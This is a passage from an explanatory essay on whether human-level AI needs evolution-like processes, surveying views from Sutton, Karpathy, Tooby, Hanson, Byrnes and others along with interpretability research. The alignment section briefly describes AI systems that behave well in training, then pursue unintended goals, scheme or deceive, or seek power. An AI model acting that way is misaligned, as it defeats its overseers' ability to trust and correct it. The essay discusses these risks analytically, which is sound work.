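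The zebra and the deer mice support Karpathy on this point, but the size of the genome supports part of Sutton's view. A squirrel's genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, so most of the detail in its adult brain has to come from its own life, including its map of the wood and its knowledge of which branches will bear its weight. Squirrels are therefore good evidence that an agent can start with that little information, though not that it can start with none.

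Pretraining gives a language model much more to start with than a genome gives an animal. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, almost 190 times the capacity of the human genome. When Patel interviewed Karpathy, he objected that evolution gives an animal a way to find knowledge, whereas pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy answered that pretraining both stores facts and builds circuits that let the model learn from the text it is given. He suspects that the facts hinder models, because models rely on them when they face something unusual. He would like to remove most of the knowledge and keep what he calls a "cognitive core", which would make the result of pretraining more like a genome.

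Sutton's criticism applies better to pretraining than to language model training as a whole. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems gives a model a goal and feedback on whether it succeeded. Sutton accepts this for mathematics but says that the physical world is different, because there an agent has to discover the consequences of its actions. He has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he now estimates that language models account for roughly a quarter of intelligence.

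### Borrowing from evolved minds

Defenders of the process claim can use Karpathy's reply. If pretraining works because people wrote the text, then language models don't show that engineers can do without evolution, since the models learned from text produced by brains that evolved.

This is historically accurate. Every successful language model has depended on writing by people, and Karpathy admits that nobody has an algorithm that can learn everything from its own experience in the world. AlphaZero is the best evidence that a program can learn without human examples, but it plays only board games. So it remains possible that human-level intelligence could not have appeared anywhere unless evolution had produced it first.

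This claim is much weaker than the sceptics' original one, which was that engineers would have to repeat something like evolution's search. Borrowing from existing text avoids repeating that search, and a company can train on the text as often as it likes. The weaker claim also has no practical consequences for engineers, because anything they build already depends on their own evolved minds.

A machine that learns from text starts with a store of shared ideas, which the first humans didn't have. Byrnes suggests that early humans had no reason to share ideas if nobody was listening, and no reason to listen if nobody was sharing. This problem, which the machine avoids, may account for some of the delay before humans built a technological civilization.

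Text records what people said but not the brain wiring that let them say it, so training has to find its own way of producing similar text. It can recover an inherited ability only if that ability leaves traces in what people write. Grammar leaves traces in every sentence, but the reflexes that keep a zebra or a toddler upright leave very few, since nobody needs to write them down. If language models acquire evolved abilities through text, we should expect them to be better at what people write about than at what people do without thinking. Developers can collect other kinds of data, such as video and recordings of robots, but people have not spent thousands of years accumulating them.

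### How many words does a learner need?

Children learn to talk from far less language than any large model is trained on. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites evidence that children process grammar much like adults by age five, after hearing about 50 million words. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is over 200,000 times as many words, at about three-quarters of a word per token.

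The comparison is unfair in one respect because Llama 3 also learned law, chemistry and programming, which five-year-olds don't know. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, offers a fairer one. Researchers train language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words, and the organizers test them. Since 2025, models may read the text at most ten times. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a fourth round, which adds Dutch and Chinese to English.

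Language models can learn basic grammar without training on trillions of words. One of the main tests, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. Bazin and colleagues report that the best model got 81% right after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%, and a group's majority answer scores 96%. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models trained on 100 million words are comparable on this test to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

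The models do much worse on rarer constructions, which linguists have long used to argue that children must start with some knowledge of grammar. To turn "the boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" to the front: "Is the boy who is smiling happy?" A learner who picked up the simpler rule of moving the first "is" would say "Is the boy who smiling is happy?" Small models hardly beat chance on questions like these, and training them on 50 million words instead of 10 million didn't help. They tend to follow rules about word order rather than rules about how phrases fit inside each other. Models trained on 100 million words are also much worse than children at detecting when a speaker breaks the unspoken rules of conversation.

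Bazin and colleagues conclude that these results don't refute the argument for inborn knowledge of grammar, although some researchers had said that language models do. The results don't prove it either. A child sees and touches what people are talking about and gets answers when it speaks, so it has far more to go on than its 50 million words. The competition's organizers have tried adding pictures, with little success so far, though this may be partly because of how they supplied them. BabyLM models are also tiny. Many have around 100 million parameters or fewer, compared with a brain's 10¹⁴ synapses.

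The ability to learn from text in the prompt, which Karpathy considers very important, seems to need even more data. Charpentier and colleagues looked into testing the small models with prompts alone, without examples or task-specific training, but concluded that the ability doesn't develop robustly from so little data. They cite earlier research in which the circuits for this ability formed only after a network had trained on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, dozens of times as much language as a child has heard by age five.

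Children still learn language far more efficiently than these models, which matters if intelligence is measured by how efficiently a system learns. If it is measured by performance, the models' inefficiency matters only while the extra text they need is hard to get or too expensive to train on. Either way, a small amount of inherited information could explain much of the children's lead. For example, a few lines of code can make a network look for the same pattern everywhere in a picture, which greatly reduces the number of examples it needs. If children owe their lead to inherited biases of this kind, those biases fit into the genome's 750 megabytes along with the instructions for the rest of the body. Finding them is hard. In the 2025 competition, no new entry trained on 100 million words beat the organizers' own versions of the previous year's winning design.

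## Does intelligence have a simple core, or is it many special mechanisms?

If a few lines of code can give a network a useful bias, perhaps all of intelligence rests on a few general rules that people could write. It may instead require thousands of separate mechanisms, each suited to one kind of problem. In that case, a long blind search seems a more natural way to get them, and both the structure claim and the design claim are more plausible.

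### A society of specialists

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described the mind in 1986 as a society of small parts, none of them intelligent. When a child builds a tower of blocks, a part Minsky called Builder starts the tower, adds blocks and stops at the right moment. To add a block, Builder uses three simpler parts, Find, Get and Put, which rely on still simpler ones for seeing, grasping and moving. A rival part, Wrecker, produces the urge to knock the tower down, and hunger can interrupt the game. Minsky thought that no single principle explained intelligence and its power came from the variety of its parts.

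John Tooby, a founder of evolutionary psychology, reached a similar view by studying evolved minds. In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (2015), he argued that any program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others. Brains are tiny compared with the world, so evolution kept shortcuts that ignore almost everything and work very well in one area, such as judging distances, reading faces or avoiding infection. Disgust, for example, keeps people away from spoiled meat, but it also puts them off a clean sweet shaped like something dirty.

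Tooby called the mind's specialized programs "idiot savants". Combining many of them leaves fewer problems that none can handle, though some always remain. Combining them is difficult because the brain has to work out when each program helps, translate between programs that store information differently, and settle conflicts. Tooby experienced such a conflict halfway up a cliff in the Sierra Nevada, when his terror of falling interfered with climbing to safety. He thought evolution solved these problems, to the extent it did, by selecting whole bundles of programs for how well they controlled an animal's actions.

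Tooby thought evolution had tried a tiny and special subset of the possible programs, and he expected engineers to build specialized programs that no animal has. So he held something like the structure claim but rejected the process claim that only evolution could produce intelligence.

The economist Robin Hanson defends a related view about technology in general. He thinks most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, as well as the big ones. He made this case in late 2008, when he and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about the future of AI in blog posts later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). One of his main examples was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, which would help them build better ones still. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand professionals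 the first computer mouse they had ever seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. If a few deep insights were enough for explosive progress, the team should have raced ahead of everyone, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson expects the key to intelligence to be many tools that are not fully general, because specific tools provide most of the value in every other technology. He thinks intelligence is more like living things and industries, which improve through many small changes, than like academic subjects, which can often be reduced to a few essentials.

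This led Hanson to defend Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat and his colleagues entered common-sense knowledge by hand, starting in the 1980s. Lenat had earlier built EURISKO, a program that modified its own rules of thumb. He concluded that such programs learned slowly mainly because they contained so little knowledge, and that a cleverer design wouldn't help much until people added more.

### Rules that generate the facts

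Yudkowsky thought EURISKO lacked something else, the kind of abstract insight that lets people skip most of a search. When Hanson pressed him about Cyc, he pointed to some of his earlier essays. In one, he imagines a world where people evolved the ability to add but have never understood how it works. Their experts try to build an artificial adder by entering facts one at a time, such as "seven plus six is thirteen". Others propose copying the brain or evolving an adder.

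A table of sums for every pair of numbers below 1,000 has a million entries, and one for numbers below a million has a trillion. Someone who knows how to carry digits needs only the 100 sums of single digits to add numbers of any length. In Yudkowsky's view, a field that seems to need endless content may not yet have found the rule that generates it.

The story shows that this *can* happen, but Yudkowsky chose a subject that we already know has a short rule. Nobody knows a short rule for what to say to a grieving friend or how to tell whether milk has gone bad. Hanson could also reply that he never denied the value of general principles, only that they account for most of intelligence.

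In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky gave a separate answer about Engelbart, arguing that what matters is how quickly a system's output becomes an input to its own improvement. A better mouse made Engelbart's programmers a little faster but didn't change their brains. A mind that improved its own thinking would have a much tighter feedback loop, and Yudkowsky thought a similar difference explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't.

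Language models have since provided some evidence for each of their views. Hanson wrongly expected programs that could use Cyc to arrive well before programs that could learn from ordinary human writing. A short general method was enough for language models to acquire knowledge from ordinary text, and hardly anyone gave them Cyc. But Hanson was right that content matters a great deal, since Karpathy's short training program can do nothing useful without a huge amount of text.

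### The ideal agent AIXI

The most extreme version of the simple-core view is a formula. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 as a definition of a perfectly intelligent agent and called it AIXI. The agent receives observations and rewards, and treats every possible computer program as a theory of the world that might be producing them. It discards the programs that don't match what it has seen so far, and then follows the plan π that makes this sum as large as possible:

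Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × R(π, q)

The sum runs over all the remaining programs *q*, where ℓ(q) is the length of *q* in bits and R(π, q) is the total reward the plan π would earn if *q* were the true program. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so simple theories count for more.

Suppose two programs remain, one 10 bits long and the other 13. The shorter one has eight times the weight. If one plan earns a reward of 1 only when the shorter program is correct, and another earns 10 only when the longer one is correct, AIXI picks the second plan, because it multiplies each reward by the program's relative weight, and 10 × 1 is more than 1 × 8.

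No computer can run AIXI. There are infinitely many programs to check, and some of them run forever without producing the next observation. Turing's halting result implies that no general method can identify all of those. Limiting the programs' length and running time makes the sum computable but still impractical, because there are about 2 × 10³⁰¹ programs of up to 1,000 bits.

Tooby said there could be no master algorithm for general intelligence. AIXI is a master algorithm of a sort, so he was wrong if he meant that nobody could define one. But his argument depended on brains being small compared with the world, and AIXI has no such limit. A machine with limited time has to take shortcuts, and AIXI's formula doesn't show which ones or how many. The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a similar point when he declined to count AIXI as a simple theory of intelligence. Physics describes every animal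 in principle, but that doesn't make it a simple theory of biology.

Whether a few shortcuts are enough depends on how much the world's problems have in common. If they had nothing in common, getting better at one would never help with another. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2022) that real environments are highly ordered, and that a relatively simple structure exploits this order wherever it appears. That would explain how people whose ancestors evolved on the savannah walked on the Moon.

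There is a little experimental evidence for a simple core. In a comment on Alex_Altair's post *Agent foundations* (2025), Cole Wyeth says he had predicted that language models would be reasonably good at guessing the output of random programs weighted by length, as in AIXI's formula, without being trained to do so, and that this seems to be true. He also mentions Peter Bloem's finding that training a network on a task of this kind makes it better at predicting text. If so, some of what a network needs for human language is not specific to language or to people. But Wyeth calls the connection with the ideal theory very loose, and this training gives a network only a head start, far short of full ability.

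### The Bitter Lesson

Most of the evidence for general methods comes from the history of AI. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes four fields in which researchers first built their own knowledge into their systems, then were outperformed by methods that relied on computing power.

| Field | What researchers built in | What did better |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | The special structure of the game | Massive search, which beat the world champion in 1997 |
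| Go | Human understanding and features of the game | Search combined with learning from self-play, about 20 years later |
| Speech recognition | Words, speech sounds and the shape of the vocal tract | Statistical models, and later deep learning |
| Vision | Edges, cylinders and other hand-picked features | Deep networks with very few built-in assumptions |

Sutton's explanation is that computing keeps getting cheaper. Suppose a chess expert's knowledge improves a program as much as ten times the computing power would. At the old rate of a tenfold increase every 6.7 years, a program without that knowledge reaches the same level in less than seven years. But the expert's program can use the faster computers too, so it falls behind only if its built-in knowledge keeps it from making full use of them. Sutton thinks this usually happens, because the knowledge complicates a method and makes it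 less able to benefit from extra computation. He concedes that building in knowledge and using more computation don't have to conflict, but says they tend to in practice, partly because time spent on one is taken from the other.

In "The Bitter Lesson," Sutton calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex," although people often read the essay as a claim that minds are simple. He concludes that, because of this complexity, people shouldn't try to write those contents down and should build only the methods that can find and capture it. He names two methods, search and learning, that keep improving with more computation.

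So Sutton and Minsky could agree about what an intelligent system looks like inside and disagree only about how to get one. Sutton thinks the outer search can be simple but the inner system can't. His view supports the design claim for the inner system and is compatible with the structure claim, but it contradicts the inference that a messy mind must come from a messy method.

His examples have limits. Chess and Go have fixed rules and a clear winner, and speech recognition has a correct transcript, so it is clear what more computation should achieve. Vision networks, another of his examples, still have built-in knowledge in the form of convolution, which searches for the same small patterns all over a picture. Convolution suits almost any photograph, unlike a list of the features of cars. The lesson may be only that built-in knowledge should be very general, not that there should be none.

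### Minai's reply

Ali Minai, an engineer who studies complex systems, replied to Sutton in 2025. He argued that complex systems need specific, irregular structure to work, that generic systems lack this structure, and that evolution is the best source of it we have. An animal's nervous system includes a hippocampus, a cerebellum, a spinal cord and many other parts, each with a different structure and function, rather than being one large learning device.

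Minai distinguishes four processes that shape an animal's behaviour at different speeds. Evolution supplies a starting structure over millions of years. Development builds the body and brain in stages, so that learning at each stage builds on what earlier stages set up. Learning then fits the nervous system to its surroundings, and the parts of the body and brain coordinate from moment to moment to produce an action. Ordinary machine learning starts with a generic network and leaves nearly everything to learning, which Minai thinks is why it needs so much data.

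He also sees a problem with Tooby's plan to collect specialists. Nobody has a complete list of the tasks an intelligent being must perform, so however many programs engineers combine, there will always be another task to cover. Programs that work in very different ways may also conflict when combined. Animals largely avoid this because their parts evolved and grew together.

Minai concedes that learning produces specific structure even in a network that starts out generic. This fits Sutton's position, since he never wanted the finished system to be generic. If training can produce irregular structure when a task requires it, evolution is only one of several sources of that structure. Minai can still argue that evolved structure is better or saves a lot of learning. The BabyLM results support the claim that it saves learning, but a few well-chosen biases might do the same without many special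 mechanisms.

### Is the cortex a simple core?

Steven Byrnes, who compares the genome to a program that people could write, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered, not even in building language models. He offers the human cortex as proof that this core exists. He describes the cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random connections, with about 100 million repeating units of roughly six layers each.

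Byrnes bases his argument on how much one brain design can do. Eight billion people have essentially the same brain, and they use it to farm, write software and run companies. When someone invents a new remote-controlled robot, people with that same brain can pick up the controls and improve within hours. Byrnes thinks a future AI will be just as general and need very little computing power, perhaps a single gaming graphics card even for its training.

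An obvious objection is that somebody would have found such an algorithm by now if it existed. Byrnes answers that simple ideas can stay hidden for a long time. For example, people could have put wheels on suitcases much earlier than they did. This is a fair answer, but it makes the theory hard to test, since every year without a discovery is compatible with it.

Minai also calls the neocortex a generic processor, but he points out that it does all its work together with older, more specialized structures. Its uniformity therefore doesn't show that it would be intelligent by itself. Crows plan and use tools without a six-layered cortex, so if intelligence has a simple core, the six layers are probably just one way of building it.

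Hanson and Byrnes also interpret the small difference between humans and chimpanzees in opposite ways. Byrnes notes that little evolution separates them and concludes that whatever lets people build rockets can't be very complicated. Hanson thinks that several modest changes to the brain made language and culture possible, and that culture then accumulated the content. The two explanations are compatible up to a point, but they differ on what a single brain can do without other people's discoveries. No human raised without a culture has ever invented much, which favours Hanson's explanation. But chimpanzees raised among humans don't learn calculus, so access to the content isn't enough either.

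### Would a clean theory make AI safer?

The dispute matters for *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If intelligence follows a few precise principles, researchers might be able to prove things about advanced AI before anyone builds it. Otherwise, they have to study each system once it exists.

Ngo raised this question in 2018 by comparing momentum with evolutionary fitness. Both are useful ideas, but physicists can define momentum in an equation and prove things about it, while no biologist can write a simple formula for an animal's fitness from its basic traits, because fitness depends on practically everything about the animal and its surroundings. Ngo called the view that intelligence is more like momentum "realism about rationality". He was sceptical of it because human intelligence, animal intelligence and neural networks are all messy.

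The field with the most at stake is agent foundations, which looks for a mathematical theory of anything that pursues goals. Alex_Altair, who works in the field, compares it to Turing's theory of computation, which came before modern computers and didn't rely on experiments. An anonymous critic in the comments replies that computation may be a rare case of an everyday idea with a neat theory behind it. The critic adds that a theory of agents should help explain existing ones, such as people and today's AI systems. Alex_Altair agrees that the theory must eventually apply to real systems, but says that after more than three years of work there isn't yet a theory to test.

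One commenter had defended the search for simple laws by arguing that the people who worked out the planets' orbits followed in the tradition of those who expected simple mathematics, even though the early guess of circles was wrong. Ngo replied that this works for planets but not for questions like what makes people happy or a new company succeed, where experiment gets further than elegant equations. By late 2025 he had changed his mind, writing under Alex_Altair's post that he now endorses something very close to the view he had criticized, and would treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

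The theory Ngo now hopes for has room for Minsky's society. He wants exact mathematics for an agent made of parts that cooperate and compete. Decision theorists often assume that such a group should act on a weighted average of its members' interests, and he uses cake to show what goes wrong. If Alice gets a share *a* of a cake and Bob gets the rest, and each cares only about the amount, the group tries to maximize

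w·a + (1 − w)·(1 − a)

where *w* is the weight on Alice's interests. With w = 0.6, an even split scores 0.5 and giving Alice everything scores 0.6, so Bob gets nothing. Any weight above a half has the same result, and any weight below a half gives Bob the whole cake. At exactly a half, the group doesn't care who gets it. The familiar rule that one person cuts and the other chooses does much better, because neither gains by cheating. Ngo thinks a theory of agents should be about rules like this one. If he is right, a mind can have many conflicting parts and still obey clean laws, though he hasn't yet worked out the theory.

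Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that a simple core of intelligence would make alignment harder. A system with a false belief makes wrong predictions, so training keeps correcting it, and many different starting points lead to roughly the same accurate picture of the world. Nothing comparable corrects goals, so a system can behave well on every training example and still pursue something its makers never wanted when conditions change. His example is evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who invented contraception. On this argument, ability carries over to new situations better than good intentions do, and a simpler core would make ability carry over further.

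How suddenly a dangerous system could appear also depends on who is right. If Hanson is right that progress takes thousands of small insights, abilities should arrive gradually and many groups should have similar ones, which gives people time to notice problems. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that once a brain-like algorithm does anything impressive, making it superhuman at almost everything might take between zero and 30 person-years of work. A commenter doubts that a simple core implies such fast progress, noting that modern language models also have one, which a guide of about 30 pages could explain, but getting from that core to current systems still took many years of research. This is the best available evidence, and it favours Hanson, although it comes from only one kind of AI.

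### Legible algorithms and natural minds

Byrnes, who wrote *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* partly with safety in mind, expects people to write the learning algorithm themselves. They would then know whether it plans ahead and what it counts as a reward, and could try to design the rewards carefully. Some people worry that an automated search will instead produce an intelligent algorithm that invents its own rewards and plans how to get them, without anyone knowing it works this way.

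This would be a real but limited advantage. Someone can read every line of a learning algorithm and still not know what it has learned, and if Sutton is right about the contents of minds, there is no short description of what it has learned. By 2025, Byrnes also expected brain-like AI to be much harder to align than language models and more prone to scheming and deception.

Minai argues that AI that works more like an animal would instead be easier for people to understand and trust. This is plausible, since people have lived with animals for a very long time and are fairly good at telling when a dog is frightened or about to bite. A language model, by contrast, can behave sensibly in a hundred conversations and then fail in a way that no person or animal would.

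But we could understand another intelligence and still not be safe with it. *The Selfish Machine* points out that natural selection is ruthlessly competitive and that altruism and cooperation evolve only under particular conditions. It infers that even intelligent aliens would probably share some human vices, including selfishness and a hunger for power, unless they had completely left their evolutionary origins behind. An AI whose structure came from evolution might have them too.

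Tooby thought our fear of power-hungry machines was a product of evolution, because we imagine AI systems joining primate dominance struggles. The systems of 2015 had at most trivial motives, and he thought it would be insane to give them rich ones. He worried more about people using AI to win their own conflicts. His warning against rich motives applies more to Minai's proposal than to Sutton's, because Minai wants engineers to learn partly from animals' drives.

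Engineers might try to copy the useful structure and leave out the aggression. Minai's own account of animals suggests this would be hard, because their parts evolved together and work as a whole. Tooby's view that selection acted on programs in bundles suggests the same. The circuits that make an animal persistent and curious may overlap with those that make it fight, and nobody yet knows the brain well enough to separate them.

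## Are trained AI systems any tidier than brains?

Researchers can read and change every number in a trained network, so they can partly take it apart circuit by circuit, which nobody can yet do with a brain. They can therefore check the structure claim, that a human-level system must have the irregular, many-layered structure of an evolved brain, by looking inside real engineered systems.

Engineers write the training program, but gradient descent produces the network's internal structure. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) points out that people understand the arithmetic of each artificial neuron exactly, but not why all that arithmetic produces the network's behaviour. An engineered network could be tidy or messy inside, and the only way to find out is to examine it.

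### How a language model adds 36 and 59

In 2025 Anthropic published a study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku on its Transformer Circuits Thread site. The researchers split the model's internal activity into "features", patterns that each tend to appear for one recognizable kind of input, and traced which features activate which others. To learn what the arithmetic features respond to, they gave the model all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99.

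For 36 + 59, the model uses two paths at the same time:

- On the approximate path, features for adding numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
- On the exact path, features for adding numbers that end in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for a sum that ends in 5.

The two results then combine. If "near 92" means anything from 88 to 97, the only number in that range ending in 5 is 95.

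When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the textbook method children learn, which is to add the units, carry the one and then add the tens. It had learned from people's explanations how to explain sums, but gradient descent had produced a different method for calculating them.

No engineer would write an addition routine like this, with two partial methods that both have to run. But the model also reuses the parts in an orderly way, much as a program calls one routine from many places. The feature for 6 + 9 becomes active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation began at minute 6 and the previous ones had lasted about 39 minutes. It also becomes active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Counting from 1959, the year before the journal began, volume 36 came out in 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one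 for 9 + 9, the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998.

The study's method can't trace how the model selects which earlier words affect each step, so the real mechanism has more parts than the diagram shows.

Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a tidier account, based on three mid-sized models. They found that these models represent numbers on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. Roughly, the distance along the spring gives a number's size, and the position around the coil gives its place in a repeating cycle, such as its last digit. Adding then works like turning the hand of a clock. On a dial with ten marks, each unit is a turn of 36°, so 6 + 9 becomes

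6 × 36° + 9 × 36° = 540° = 360° + 180°

The hand goes round once and stops at 180°, which is the mark for 5.

The two paths in Claude also track size and last digit. The two studies may therefore describe similar mechanisms, one as a collection of special cases and the other as a formula. If so, some of the apparent mess comes from how researchers describe the network.

Gradient descent can also find a completely clean method when a network only has to learn addition. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small network to add long numbers and verified its entire algorithm, including the rare cases. They then reused its circuits in a network that also subtracts.

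### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument that training produces mess. Its evidence starts with Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Visitors chose one or more of 15 images as parents, and the site produced altered offspring. A small neural network drew each image by calculating each pixel's colour from its position. Over many generations, visitors turned abstract blobs into butterflies, apples and a skull.

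Kumar and colleagues took the network that draws the skull, replaced its connection strengths with random ones, and used gradient descent to train it to draw the same picture. The two skulls look identical. The networks are small enough that researchers can display each neuron's output at every pixel as an image, and these images are very different between the two networks.

In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears early and lasts through the later layers, and different neurons handle the skull's outline, eyes and mouth. The trained network produces irregular patches for twelve layers, and the two halves of the image match only in the final layer. Changing a single connection in the evolved network can open the skull's mouth or close one eye, while such changes in the trained network just smear the picture.

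Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organization a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because several unconnected pieces do what one could, and entangled because things that should be independent affect each other. They suspect that large AI models have the same problem, and that it makes them worse at handling unfamiliar material, creating new things and continuing to learn.

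This is the opposite of what we would expect from the structure claim, since the evolved network is the tidy one. But evolution in Picbreeder was very unusual. People did the selecting, and they like symmetry. The networks also started very small and grew, so the skull's ancestors were symmetric long before they looked like skulls. And nobody was aiming for a skull. When Kenneth Stanley, one of the paper's authors, and a colleague evolved networks towards fixed Picbreeder images in 2011, the results had more neurons and connections than the originals. Kumar and colleagues therefore think that the lack of a fixed target may matter more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

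The evidence that language models are fractured is weaker. GPT-3 correctly added up three pencils, two pens and four erasers but failed three times out of three with chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had separate ways of counting for each. GPT-4 gets both right. As Kumar and colleagues note, we can't tell from this whether it became more unified inside or just learned more special cases. The Claude study gives some reason to think language models can become more unified. The model uses the same feature for 6 + 9 with journals and star tables, and many of its features for a concept such as "small" are the same in English, French and Chinese. Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more features between languages than a smaller model does. A network that learns one picture lacks the variety that would push it towards general parts.

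### Training for tidiness

Two studies from 2026 looked for ways to get tidier networks out of gradient descent. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, worked with the same skull and other pictures. They changed each connection slightly and asked an AI model whether the result still showed a skull:

score = connections that pass / all non-zero connections

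Repeatedly removing neurons that nearly duplicated others, and retraining after each round, cut one network from 5,477 connections to 343 and made its inner patterns visibly more symmetric. Networks shrunk to the same size by standard methods scored zero. Scores also dropped quickly when a network had a few layers too many or too few. The score is flawed because a connection that does nothing would also pass, but the pictures of the neurons also suggest that gradient descent can reach fairly tidy solutions but usually doesn't.

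Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the loss instead. They added a second, small network that tries to compress the first network's internal activity and then reconstruct it. Regular patterns are easier to compress than irregular ones, so the main network now has to minimize

loss = task error + λ × reconstruction error

where λ sets how much tidiness counts. A network trained this way to draw the Picbreeder butterfly had noticeably more regular insides.

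The researchers tested whether tidiness is useful by training networks to do division in a number system that wraps round at 97. There, 1 ÷ 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which wraps round to 1. An ordinary network got its training examples right within 1,000 steps but failed on nearly all new ones for tens of thousands of steps. By about step 79,000, it could solve almost all of them. Regular patterns had been forming inside it during the wait. Adding the second network cut the typical wait to about a twelfth, but it saved less computation than that because each step involved training two networks.

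Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley worked on both this study and the skull study. The earlier paper suggested that only open-ended search might produce well-organized networks. The later one suggests that gradient descent can also produce them if the loss includes the right extra term, although the evidence so far comes from small networks.

### What single neurons do

For years, most researchers thought single neurons were the wrong place to look for order. Anthropic (2023) called the neuron an unnatural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. The usual example was a neuron in the vision network InceptionV1 that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

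Nick Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that researchers misread this evidence. Cammarata helped find some of the original examples and now works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models. The essay reports preliminary audits of an open language model, Qwen3-32B, which count each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Roughly 90% of these cases have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model interpretable.

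The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job, and Cammarata treats it as a rough indication. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata counts this as one job with an offshoot. But the change also resembles Jacob's account of the lung, in which an old part acquired a new use close to its existing one, so a sceptic could reasonably call it tinkering.

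Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer made sense. When Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Much of the mess in that network was therefore an engineering fault that people could fix.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, also at Goodfire, tested short descriptions of neurons by giving them to an AI model, which could tell text that activates a neuron from random text 95% of the time. They concede that some neurons have several unrelated jobs.

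*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examined both what activates each neuron in a model and what the neuron contributes to the model's output. It tested its interpretations of neurons by switching them off. One neuron in a Llama model becomes active for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist. Its effect on the output connects these seemingly unrelated topics, because in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely.

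Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90% figure, because a neuron that contributes unrelated concepts at different times could still pass their test.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that many interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random connections. The title refers to a brain-scanning experiment in which researchers using standard statistics found "social" activity in a dead salmon. Predicting when a neuron will be active is a harder test than producing a plausible explanation of it, so the results of Tigges and colleagues deserve more weight than the 90% estimate.

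### Irregularity, reuse and damage

In overall structure, language models are much more regular than brains. A typical one is a stack of layers with the same layout, while an animal's brain has many parts that are built differently. Any irregularity in a language model is mostly in its connection strengths.

Brains and trained AI systems are more alike in how they reuse their parts. Most of the cortical regions Anderson studied serve many kinds of task, but each region contains millions of neurons, so it isn't directly comparable to a single neuron with one main job. The 6 + 9 feature fits his idea that many abilities share a local circuit that performs one low-level operation.

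Trained models also accumulate old parts, much as evolved systems do. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that when developers train a model further after pretraining, the new behaviour reuses functions its neurons had already acquired. Most of the methods they tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seem to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

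Tolerance of damage is the hardest to compare. In a model called Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which activates only some of its specialized blocks for each token, Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those blocks. The loss rose by 2.9%. For a language model, the loss is the average of

−ln(probability given to the correct next token)

so a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of 13.5%. Raising that loss by 2.9% lowers the probability to about 12.8%, which is a small change.

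inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous reply to Goodfire, applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9% of its neurons for each token and the largest only 21.5%. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of ordinary, non-specialized models, by between 1.4 and about six times.

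In both experiments, the researchers switched off the least active neurons, chosen separately for each token, so a neuron that was off for one token could be on for the next. A stroke, by contrast, kills cells permanently, however active they were. The experiments therefore show that most neurons contribute little at any given moment, but not that a model would still work well if it lost them permanently.

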